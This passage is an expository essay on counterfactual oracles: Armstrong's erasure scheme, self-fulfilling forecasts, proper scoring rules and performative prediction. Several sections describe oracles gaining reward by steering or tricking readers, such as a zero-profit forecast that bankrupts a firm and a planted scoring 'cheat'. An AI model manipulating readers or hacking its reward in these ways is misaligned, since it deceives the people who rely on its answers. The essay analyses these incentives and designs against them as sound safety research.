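# Usefulness of predictions about a world where the answer goes unread

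## An oracle trained only on answers nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Researchers have long discussed oracles as a comparatively safe way to use a very capable AI, since people read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out a design called a counterfactual oracle in 2017. It earns reward only on rare, random occasions when a machine hides the oracle's answer from everybody, so the answer that earns the most is a forecast of what happens when nobody reads it.

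People usually do read the answer, though. The counterfactual oracle describes the unread world, which is the course of events if the machine hides the answer, but its users live in the read world, where people see it. This difference doesn't affect the date of an eclipse, but it can greatly affect a company's profits, because the people who produce those profits may read the answer.

### A forecast that closes the company

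The obvious way to train an oracle, rewarding it when its answer comes true, can reward predictions that cause their own fulfilment. In Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors*, the owner of a company worth a million dollars, with a yearly profit of about $100,000, asks a smart AI for next year's expected profit. The AI answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen a major problem, gives up, and puts the money into something else. The company folds, which makes the forecast correct. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a stock-market version in which a trusted oracle predicts that a share will be worth nothing in a week, the prediction bankrupts the firm, and the oracle receives full reward.

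Zero and ten million dollars can both be accurate answers to the same question about the same company. Suppose the AI had said ten million. Armstrong's owner then looks for a project that could earn that much, finds one enormous gamble, and cancels everything else to pay for it, and the project succeeds.

The response function r maps a forecast o to the outcome r(o) that follows when people read it. A forecast is self-consistent (Armstrong's word is "self-confirming") if it equals the outcome it brings about, so that r(o) = o. Rewarding accuracy pushes an oracle towards forecasts that are at least close to self-consistent, but such a forecast may carry no information about how things stood before anyone asked.

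In the example that gives the post its title, a rich donor has already written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but asks you to predict the gift before handing it over. Whatever amount you name, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for a pound less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and you get nothing. If the donor instead adds a pound to your prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The size of the original cheque doesn't affect either result. Armstrong grants that real donors don't behave like this, and thinks that most forecasts change outcomes only slightly. The worrying cases are forecasts that themselves suggest a new course of action, such as a forecast of zero profit given to an owner who had been planning to carry on.

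The oracle can find "zero" without malice, by searching for answers that score well. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, adds that the risk grows the more freedom the oracle has in phrasing its answer, and that for some questions people want the opposite of a self-fulfilling forecast. Someone who asks about future dangers hopes for a self-defeating forecast, one that makes its own outcome less likely because people act on it. An oracle rewarded for being right about the world where its answer is read has no incentive to give one.

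### How erasure works

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017; revised in 2018 with Xavier O'Rorke as co-author) proposes a remedy, which is rewarding the oracle only when its answer can't have influenced anybody.

1. The user, Alice, specifies a quantity F that the world will settle by some date, such as the company's profit next year. For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of F is the event's probability.
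2. The oracle produces its answer, a number o.
3. A random draw decides whether erasure, the event E, takes place. Its probability is low.
4. If E takes place, o stays locked inside the system and nobody ever sees it. Once the date arrives, an automatic program looks up the actual value of F from a source that Alice fixed beforehand, compares it with o, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o).
5. If E doesn't take place, the oracle immediately gets zero, whatever it answered, and its task is over. Alice then reads o.

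In one line, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The oracle has to answer before the random draw that decides whether its answer is erased. If it knew in advance that no erasure was coming, every possible answer would earn zero, and the reward would not favour a sensible answer over a meaningless one. Since it doesn't know, it has to give one answer for both cases, and only the erased case can earn a reward. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes erasure in machine-learning terms, as picking some questions at random, after the system has answered them, to serve as training examples. The correct labels for those examples come from the world, uninfluenced by the system's output.

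The automatic scoring restricts what Alice can ask. Armstrong stresses that she must define F carefully and completely, because a program must compute its value without her help after an erasure. She could in principle supply part of F herself by judging some result, but she would then need the discipline to enter honest judgements in a situation that almost never comes up. The number of questions is less of a problem, because one draw can cover many questions and the oracle's reward can be the sum of their scores.

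### Why the best answer is E(F|E)

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The standard example is the negative squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². To see that it qualifies, write m for the expected value of F. Then

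expected value of (F − o)² = variance of F + (m − o)².

As long as the forecast doesn't affect F, the forecaster can do nothing about the variance, and the other term vanishes exactly when o = m. (Not every plausible-looking penalty has this property. The absolute error |F − o| is smallest, on average, at the median.)

Armstrong also gives a general recipe, which sets S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) for any strictly convex, differentiable function g. The expected score is then the height at m of the tangent line to g at o. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the best choice is again o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives back the squared error, apart from a term F² that doesn't depend on the answer.

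Now put the squared error into the oracle's reward. Let ε be the probability of erasure. Every other case pays zero, so the expected reward for answering o is

−ε · [Var(F|E, o) + (E(F|E, o) − o)²].

The notation is slightly confusing because it uses E both for an expected value, written E( ), and for the erasure event, which appears after the bar. So E(F|E, o) is the expected value of F given that erasure happened and that the hidden answer was o.

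But if erasure happened, nobody has seen o. The owner, the staff and the customers all behave the same way whether the number locked inside the machine is zero or ten million. The hidden answer therefore drops out, and E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) for every o. The same goes for the variance. What remains is

−ε · [Var(F|E) + (E(F|E) − o)²],

which is largest when o = E(F|E). This is the unread-world answer: the expected outcome given erasure.

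In the company's case, the owner sees no forecast, carries on and makes roughly $100,000, so an answer of zero would be off by the whole amount. Because ε only multiplies the expression, the best answer is the same whether one answer in ten is erased or one in a thousand, as long as the chance of erasure isn't zero. Rarer erasures do give the oracle fewer scored examples to learn from.

The derivation assumes that the draw is random and that the hidden answer can't reach people any other way. If the machine erased answers mainly during power cuts, E(F|E) would be the expected profit in a year with power cuts. A commenter under the post on random selection points out that if several groups run their own oracles with separate draws, one oracle's answer can be erased while the others' forecasts are still published. The algebra holds for each oracle, but the world it predicts may be one where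 many people read the other oracles' forecasts.

The same algebra fails when people read the answer, because the mean and variance of F then both depend on o. An oracle can then gain by choosing an answer that makes the world easier to predict, even if that answer is slightly inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule there are situations where the best-scoring report isn't self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent report exists.

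Their bank run example illustrates this in a case with several self-consistent reports. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response function they choose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but none of them minimizes the expected squared error, which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. Announcing that a run is certain produces a run with probability 94.6%, for an expected squared error of 0.054. The highest-scoring oracle therefore overstates the risk and helps to cause the run. The response function also doesn't include the probability of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, which is the number a counterfactual oracle would give.

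### What the design buys, and its price

Erasing the answers used for training removes any reward for influencing readers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode, the reward is zero no matter what readers do, so the oracle gains nothing by steering them. In reward mode, the oracle can earn a reward, but nobody reads its answer.

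This also resolves Holtman's case. If a counterfactual oracle forecasts a heavy loss and the reader acts to avoid it, the oracle receives no penalty for the failed forecast.

Under this design, an answer can still influence the person who reads it. An owner who reads "$100,000" may do something rash because of it. The design ensures only that the oracle had no reward to gain from that effect when it produced the number.

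The oracle is not rewarded for accuracy in the world where people read its answer. In a small simulation with 26 companies, Armstrong found that training shrank the error on erased answers, while the error on published ones never fell below a certain level. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, including $350 for the best question for a counterfactual one. The announcement, *Contest* (2019), explains why such questions are hard to find. The safety "comes at a price", and the counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users, because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit".

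Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that an asker who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would rather have the oracle predict what happens when its answer is read, and report a set of values when several values are self-consistent.

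LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, has also moved towards forecasting a world where the answer is read, though it still uses a hypothetical question. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, but its training question is how likely an event would be if the system output a particular number q, for various values of q. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), separate code with explicit, auditable rules then picks among the self-consistent answers when there is more than one. Erasure needs only a random draw and a way to look up the result, whereas this approach needs a system that can accurately judge what would follow from each answer it might give. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem.

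Heitzig is right that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, and Armstrong had said much the same in 2019. The answer can still be useful. An owner who reads "$100,000" learns that no hidden disaster was likely to wipe out the company's profits if it carried on without the forecast. That helps an owner who was wondering whether to close. It helps much less if the owner has already decided to abandon the business plan, because the forecast is for a year in which the owner never saw it.

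## How much the outcome changes when the answer is read

A counterfactual oracle can correctly predict that a company would make exactly $100,000 this year if nobody read the forecast, but the company may make $60,000 or $300,000 if its owner reads it. To use the forecast sensibly, the owner needs some idea of how much reading it is likely to change the result.

The gap is the difference between the outcome when people read the forecast o and the unread-world answer:

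gap = r(o) − E(F|E).

Both terms start from the same situation and differ only in whether anybody sees the number, so the gap between them is the causal effect of reading it.

The forecast's error when the answer is read, r(o) − o, is a separate quantity from the gap. The two are equal for a well-trained counterfactual oracle, which reports o = E(F|E), so its error is exactly the effect of its own answer on events. For other forecasts they can differ a lot, and a forecast with no error can have a large gap.

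### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the revised version of the paper that proposed erasure, give the full rules of the 26-company simulation, so its response function is known. If erasure hides the forecast, company number i makes a profit of x = 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If the public sees the forecast, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes

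r(o) = 0.7x + 0.6o.

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a list of 26 numbers, all zero except for a one that marks the company, and outputs a predicted profit. With training, its squared error falls to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

The second error's final value follows from the formula. A fully trained oracle reports o = x, so the company earns 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x, and the oracle misses by 0.3x. The average of x² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The oracle therefore typically misses by about 4.4 on profits that average 12.5 in the unread world. More training can't reduce this error, because the oracle is rewarded for predicting profits in the unread world and already does so exactly.

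Take company number 20, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast. Four possible published forecasts have these effects:

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Gap | Profit minus forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.2 | −1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Publishing a forecast of zero lowers the company's profit by 1.8 compared with publishing nothing. A forecast of 3 leaves the profit unchanged, but it is off by half. The counterfactual oracle publishes 6, and the company makes 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, 10.5, is the only accurate one, and it also has the largest gap in the table. Someone who publishes 10.5 and then sees a profit of 10.5 might well conclude that the forecast had no influence, even though the profit would have been 4.5 lower without it.

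A forecaster could also try to reach the accurate forecast by correcting past mistakes. Suppose the same company faces the same conditions every year. The forecaster publishes 6 and the profit is 7.8, so the next forecast is 7.8. This produces a profit of 8.88, and publishing 8.88 produces 9.53. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. As the forecasts get more accurate, the profit moves further from what the company would have earned on its own.

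### Weaker, stronger and opposite reactions

The 0.6 in the experiment is the slope of r, which is how much the outcome rises when the published forecast rises by one. To see what the slope does, write u for the unread-world answer, g for the gap when people read u, and s for the slope. If the response function is a straight line, then

r(o) = u + g + s(o − u),

and solving r(o) = o gives the self-consistent forecast

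o* = u + g/(1 − s).

For company number 20, this is 6 + 1.8/0.4 = 10.5, as before. The next table keeps u = 6 and g = 1.8 and changes only the slope.

| Slope | Self-consistent forecast | Forecasts under repeated correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 6.72 | 6, 7.8, 5.1, 9.15, with ever wider swings |
| −0.5 | 7.2 | 6, 7.8, 6.9, 7.35, settling at 7.2 |
| 0 | 7.8 | 6, 7.8, 7.8 |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, settling at 10.5 |
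| 1 | none | 6, 7.8, 9.6, 11.4, climbing without end |
| 1.2 | −3 | 6, 7.8, 9.96, 12.55, climbing ever faster |

The unread-world answer is off by 1.8 in every row. The self-consistent forecast ranges from −3 to 10.5, and one row has no such forecast. The error in the unread-world answer depends only on how people react to that answer, while the self-consistent forecast also depends on how they would react to numbers nobody has published yet.

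A slope of zero can mean that people don't respond at all, as with an eclipse, in which case g is also zero. It can also mean that they respond to the existence of a forecast but ignore the number. Staff might work harder simply because they know the owner has asked for a prediction.

When the slope is positive, a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome, so forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, while a negative slope makes them self-defeating. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation system used by people leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and the system forecasts that a small cross-country road will be faster. Enough drivers follow this advice to jam the small road, so a shorter forecast driving time leads to a longer drive.

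When the slope is above 1, each rise in the forecast causes a larger rise in the outcome. The table's entry of −3 still solves the equation, but nobody would reach it by correcting errors, because each correction moves the forecast further away. The climb eventually stops, because a probability can't exceed 100% and customers run out of money. The forecasts then settle at or near a limit that may have little to do with the company's original prospects.

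Machine-learning researchers study the same process as performative prediction, in which predictions affect what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the field and set out its basic theorem on retraining. If developers repeatedly retrain a model on the data that its last version brought about, the model converges to a stable point, provided that the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably curved. Each retraining shrinks the distance to that point by at least a constant factor. For a straight-line response and squared error, the condition is that the slope lies between −1 and 1, and each retraining multiplies the distance by the slope's absolute value.

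Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split a model's success into learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, and steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. A counterfactual oracle can earn reward only by learning.

### Why not publish the self-consistent forecast?

If an oracle could work out that 10.5 is self-consistent, publishing 6 seems perverse, because the company makes 10.5 when people read a forecast of 10.5. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty for published predictions. They argue that readers can't draw any useful conclusion from a report unless there is some limit on how far the outcome can be from it. An oracle that reliably gave self-consistent forecasts could be useful for questions that have only one such forecast, if people also want the consequences of that forecast.

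Economists have long asked whether a public forecast can be accurate. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with a proof that accurate public forecasts of prices can exist, and Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones. In their terms, the counterfactual oracle makes a private prediction and its users then publish it.

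The proof starts by rescaling both the outcome and the forecast to lie between 0 and 1. When the forecast is 0, the outcome must be at or above it, and when the forecast is 1, the outcome must be at or below it. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a drawing exercise in which a pencil that starts on the left edge of a square and ends on the right edge can't avoid the diagonal unless it leaves the paper.

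The argument needs bounded outcomes and a continuous response function, but people often act on thresholds, which cause jumps in the response. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) describes managers who have a minimum sales target and who offer discounts or step up marketing if the sales forecast falls well short. In an invented example, a product will sell 90 units if the managers do nothing and 105 if they act, and they act whenever they read a forecast below 100. Any forecast below 100 then leads to sales of 105, and any forecast of 100 or more leads to sales of 90, so no single-number forecast can come true once the managers have read it.

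Smoothness in the underlying economy may not guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. The main result is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

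Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has its own self-consistent forecast. The company example is quite sensitive to the level of belief. If investors gave the published number a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the self-consistent forecast for company number 20 would fall from 10.5 to 8.4. The unread-world answer would still be 6, and an oracle could learn it without knowing how investors treat forecasts.

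### Accurate forecasts always exist if the forecaster can randomize

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both the continuity condition and the need to know r. The theorem requires that outcomes are bounded and that the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random. Accuracy here means calibration, which requires the average difference between outcome and forecast to be close to zero, both overall and when weighted by each test in a chosen collection. These tests can pick out particular groups of people or ranges of forecasts.

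In each round of the method, a program publishes a forecast, observes what happens, and adds the error to a running tally. It chooses the next forecast so that no possible outcome can reinforce the errors already in the tally. For example, if the tally shows that outcomes have been too high even for the highest allowed forecast, the program publishes that forecast, and the next outcome can't exceed it. If the tally changes sign between the lowest and highest forecasts, the program searches for the forecast where it is zero. After n rounds, the program keeps the prediction rules from all of them and picks one at random for each new forecast. The remaining average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

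This works because the guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A crowd that reacts to forecasts, however erratically, can't be harder to forecast than such an opponent.

In the sales example, the forecaster could publish 99.9 two-thirds of the time and 100 the rest of the time. Sales then average 105 × 2/3 + 90 × 1/3 = 100, almost exactly the average forecast. But each forecast is either too low by about 5 or too high by 10.

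Calibration looks even worse in Perdomo's own example. If the published probability of an event is 50% or less, the true probability is one percentage point higher, and if it is over 50%, the true probability is one point lower. No single forecast is self-consistent, because the true probability always differs from the published one. But a forecaster can be calibrated to within any tolerance by randomizing equally between 50% and a very slightly higher number. The event then happens about half the time, which makes it almost as unpredictable as possible, and the expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for a 50% forecast of a coin toss. Publishing 0% or 100% would reduce the expected squared error to 0.01, because the true probability would be 1% or 99%.

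Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should actively steer events, because steering can make them far more predictable. Erasure is meant to stop an oracle from steering events. In the example, an oracle that chooses between publishing 0% and 100% also chooses whether the event happens, and squared error gives no reason to prefer either. The example therefore counts against treating self-consistency as a sufficient test of a published forecast, but it is hardly a reason to let an oracle pick the outcome.

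### The perverse donor and the missing link to the facts

Armstrong's perverse donor writes a cheque for a pound less than whatever you predict, so his response function has a slope of exactly 1. That is why the only accurate prediction is zero, the bottom of the range. If you started from the original £1,000,000 and corrected your forecast after each cheque, it would fall by a pound each time and reach zero after a million corrections.

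A counterfactual oracle asked about the same donor answers £1,000,000, the amount the donor would give if nobody read a prediction. When you read this answer out, the donor gives you £999,999, so the answer is wrong by a pound. The self-consistent answer is exactly right, but you get nothing.

Whether the donor gives a penny or a hundred pounds less than predicted, the self-consistent forecast is still zero. If the donor could also fine you, the accurate forecast would be a loss equal to the largest fine allowed. Armstrong also considers a generous donor who gives a pound more than predicted, but gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999. This donor's response function has a jump, and no accurate prediction exists.

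Looser standards of accuracy don't restore the connection. If any forecast within a pound of the truth counts as correct, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies. Their average, £1,000,000, matches the original cheque only by coincidence, because the same forecasts would qualify if that cheque had been for any other amount.

Real crowds can behave somewhat like this donor. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people are "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Others are "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers trying to avoid traffic. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, the forecaster can make an accurate public prediction even if an accurate private one is impossible. The public forecast comes true because people use it to judge what others will do, even if it reflects nothing about the bank.

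### What a learning oracle settles on

An oracle that learns from published answers may not end up at the best self-consistent forecast, or at any. Armstrong ran a simulation to show this, using forecasts between −5 and 5 and a response function with two self-consistent forecasts, −2 and 4. Outcomes are much noisier around 4, so the expected squared error is 16 there and 1 at −2. But a self-correcting learner moves away from −2, because the response function has a slope of 2 there, and toward 4, where the slope is about −0.8.

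The simplest learner ignores its own influence. It starts with a random forecast, then publishes the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, 69.3% settled at 4. The others drifted down to the limit of −5 and stayed there, with an expected squared error of 9. The learner did better early in its runs than after it settled. A forecast of −2.5, which isn't quite self-consistent, would have had an error of 0.25.

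Armstrong then let the learner compare forecasts by their results. When it could publish only whole numbers, it chose −2 in about half of the runs and −3 in the others, both with an expected squared error of 1. When it could also publish tenths, it found 2.5 and published that for the rest of the run. Armstrong had planted a tiny region of perfect scores there to represent an answer that hacks the scoring system or tricks its readers.

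A counterfactual oracle with one answer in ten erased soon learned to forecast 1, the average outcome in erased rounds. By Armstrong's formula, publishing a forecast of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, so the gap is 1 and the expected squared error in the read world is 2, including noise. The oracle was therefore less accurate than the cautious whole-number learner but much more accurate than the learner that ignored its influence. It also had no incentive to use the planted cheat. Armstrong designed the response curve to show all of these behaviours, so the percentages don't indicate how often real systems would go wrong.

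The problem isn't peculiar to crude learners. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn from a suitably varied family of smooth functions, then with probability one no self-consistent forecast, leaving aside those at the very edges of the range, earns the highest expected score. A short calculation shows why. When people read the answer, the expected squared error is

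V(o) + (r(o) − o)²,

where V(o) is the variance of the outcome after people read o. At a self-consistent forecast, the second term is zero. A small step of size d away from it adds an amount proportional to d², which is tiny. The same step changes the variance by an amount proportional to d, which is much larger. So unless the variance happens to be flat at that point, stepping in one direction or the other improves the score. For a yes-or-no question the variance is r(1 − r), which is flat only where the response function is flat or the event has a probability of exactly one half.

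The resulting errors can be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the calculations finished. The best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 from the probabilities they brought about and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap between a forecast and the probabilities it brings about arbitrarily small, but the rule then penalizes errors around some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors around others. They show that no proper scoring rule can make this gap arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes.

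Uncertainty about readers creates a further bias. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, a forecaster can't be sure how strongly a decision-maker will react, and larger forecasts bring larger and more variable reactions. The forecaster can therefore reduce the expected squared error by forecasting slightly too low, which makes the reaction less variable. As an illustration, suppose a quantity would reach 4 without any reaction, and the decision-maker lowers it by the forecast times a factor that averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The self-consistent forecast is 2, but the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is about 1.88, after which the quantity averages 2.12.

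Developers can instead train an oracle to treat the world's response as fixed at each step, as in the retraining procedure above. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to get self-consistent forecasts without giving the oracle a preference between them. The starting forecast then determines which one the oracle reaches. In their bank run example, repeated correction lowers a starting forecast of 59% to 10% but raises one of 61% to 90%.

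### How large the gap is likely to be

In an online discussion of the counterfactual design, one commenter objected that its predictions can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them, depending on how many people do and how much the predictions influence them. This is mathematically correct. If investors in the company experiment gave the forecast a weight of w instead of 0.6, the oracle's error on published answers would be (w − 0.3)x, which grows without limit as w increases. The oracle's training does nothing to limit w, because it never involves a reader.

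The reply in the same discussion was that the oracle doesn't search for answers that influence people, so any influence it has will hopefully be small. Armstrong also expects most effects to be small, noting that donors can't give more than they have, and that where self-fulfilling forecasts do occur, as in politics, the outcome could often easily have gone either way already.

The objection covers every possible response function. The reply depends on the assumption that answers with large effects are rare, so an answer chosen for some other reason is unlikely to be one of them. The reply is convincing for strange answers. Armstrong imagines an AI that forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits, read as positions in the alphabet, spell "SUPERINT". The owner reads this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which earns that profit. An oracle searching for self-consistent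 forecasts might find this number. A counterfactual oracle would have no reason to report it, because nothing would make the company's profit equal that amount if the forecast went unread.

The reply is much weaker when an ordinary, truthful answer gives people a good reason to act. Armstrong's exception is a question about which share on a stock exchange is the most undervalued, since anyone who reads the answer will want to buy. A forecast that a company will lose half of its customers is similar. The oracle can make this forecast without trying to influence anyone, and the owner will still do everything possible to keep those customers. People tend to ask for forecasts when they are ready to change their plans, so reading the answer may well change the outcome more for the questions they most want to ask than for a random sample of questions.

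The unread-world answer can be far from a self-consistent one even when the gap g is small. The distance between them is g/(1 − s), where s is the slope, so with a slope of 0.95 a gap of 1 becomes a distance of 20. Users who only want to know how far off the unread-world answer will be need only g, which they can estimate by withholding some answers at random and comparing the outcomes.

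## Which decisions an unread-world answer can guide

An accurate forecast can be useless, like the £0 that correctly predicts the perverse donor's gift. If an owner reads that the company will probably go bankrupt and then saves it, the forecast was useful even though it didn't come true. The value of an unread-world answer therefore depends on what the reader has to decide, as well as on the size of the gap.

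### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions involving rain. A policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to invest in a rain dance, and so needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. A commuter who sees clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

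Write X₀ for the choice, Y for the outcome (such as rain) and π(X₀, Y) for the payoff. The effect on the payoff of a small change in the choice is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the choice for a given outcome. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because an umbrella, for example, is very useful in a storm and useless in sunshine. The product that follows is the benefit from changing the outcome, and calculating it requires knowing the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance helps only if it brings rain, so its direct benefit, ∂π/∂X₀, is zero.

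Reading a rain forecast can change whether a commuter gets wet, but not whether it rains, so the unread-world answer is also the right forecast for the world where it is read. This holds only if readers can't affect the outcome, individually or together. One driver who reads a traffic forecast can assume that their response won't affect congestion, but ten thousand drivers who read the same forecast can't. Share price forecasts raise the same difficulty, because many readers may trade on one forecast.

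Some umbrella problems are serious decisions, such as whether to replace a patient's hip or knee. Around 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, have one of these operations each year. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used 65,395 patients' insurance claims to train a model that predicts death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers estimate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients of typical risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

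Surgery can kill, though, so mortality is partly a result of the decision to operate. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore left out deaths in the first month, when surgical complications are a likely cause. This gave them an outcome that, in effect, didn't depend on the decision. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, didn't vary much with predicted mortality.

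### Four kinds of question

Most questions people would ask an oracle can be sorted by how much the reader can change the outcome. They fall between deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, and deciding whether to do a rain dance, which is meant to bring rain.

| The reader's influence on the outcome | Example | Use of the unread-world answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Will it rain this evening? | The reader can act on it as it stands |
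| A known amount | Will the company go bankrupt, if a rescue is available whose effect is known? | The reader can work out what each action would lead to |
| An unknown amount | Will this pupil drop out of school, if a new mentoring scheme is available? | It measures the problem but not the benefit of acting |
| Complete control | Will I sell my company this year? | It predicts what the reader would have chosen without it |

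The same question can belong in different rows for different people. A shopkeeper can't affect the national unemployment rate, a finance minister can affect it by an uncertain amount, and a company's owner chooses its staffing level.

An unread-world answer about the reader's own choice gives the reader no reason to choose either way. Suppose an owner asks whether they will sell their company this year, and the answer is 5%. This is a forecast of what the owner would do without reading the answer, so an owner who keeps the company because of it is treating a prediction of their own habits as advice.

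The owner can still learn something from such an answer. If the owner has no plans to sell and the answer is 95%, something will probably change the owner's mind during the year, perhaps a generous offer or a collapse in profits. The owner can't tell which from the number, but has a good reason to find out.

### A useful forecast that turns out false

Bankruptcy shows how a reader can use an unread-world answer together with a known effect. Suppose that bankruptcy would cost the owner 10, in millions of dollars, and that a rescue costs 3 and removes five-sixths of the risk. Let p be the probability of bankruptcy in the unread world, where nobody would attempt a rescue. The expected costs are

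without a rescue: 10p
with a rescue: 3 + 10p/6.

The rescue pays when 10p is larger than 3 + 10p/6, which means when p is above 0.36.

If the counterfactual oracle answers 0.6, doing nothing has an expected cost of 6 million dollars and the rescue has an expected cost of 4 million. The owner pays for the rescue, and the probability of bankruptcy falls to 0.1. The published forecast of 0.6 is now far too high, but acting on it has saved the owner an expected 2 million dollars.

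As with the managers who had a sales target, no forecast can come true if the owner takes it at face value. A forecast above 0.36 prompts a rescue, which lowers the risk to 0.1, and a forecast of 0.36 or less leaves the risk at 0.6. The same is true of every company whose unread risk is above 0.36, because a rescue always brings the risk below 0.17. So whenever the owner ought to act, a forecast that prompts action can't be accurate.

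As in the bank run example, an oracle rewarded for accuracy in the read world could also gain by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a healthier company has an unread risk of 0.3, which is too low to justify a rescue. A counterfactual oracle answers 0.3. For an oracle rewarded in the read world, that answer would also be accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.21. But an answer just above 0.36 would prompt a rescue, cutting the risk to 0.05 and the expected squared error to about 0.14. The oracle would therefore get a higher reward for leading the owner to spend 3 million dollars to save an expected 2.5 million.

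All of this relies on the owner knowing what the rescue does. With an unread risk of 0.6, the decision depends entirely on that effect:

| Share of the risk removed | Risk after a rescue | Expected cost with a rescue | Expected cost without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-sixths | 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Half | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| One-fifth | 0.48 | 7.8 | 6 |

An owner who doesn't know which row applies can't decide from 0.6 alone, but a lower answer can be enough. If the unread risk is 0.2, even a perfect rescue would save only 2 and cost 3, so the owner can reject it without knowing how well it works. When the effect of acting is unknown, an unread-world answer is more useful for ruling out an expensive action than for justifying one.

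### Rankings

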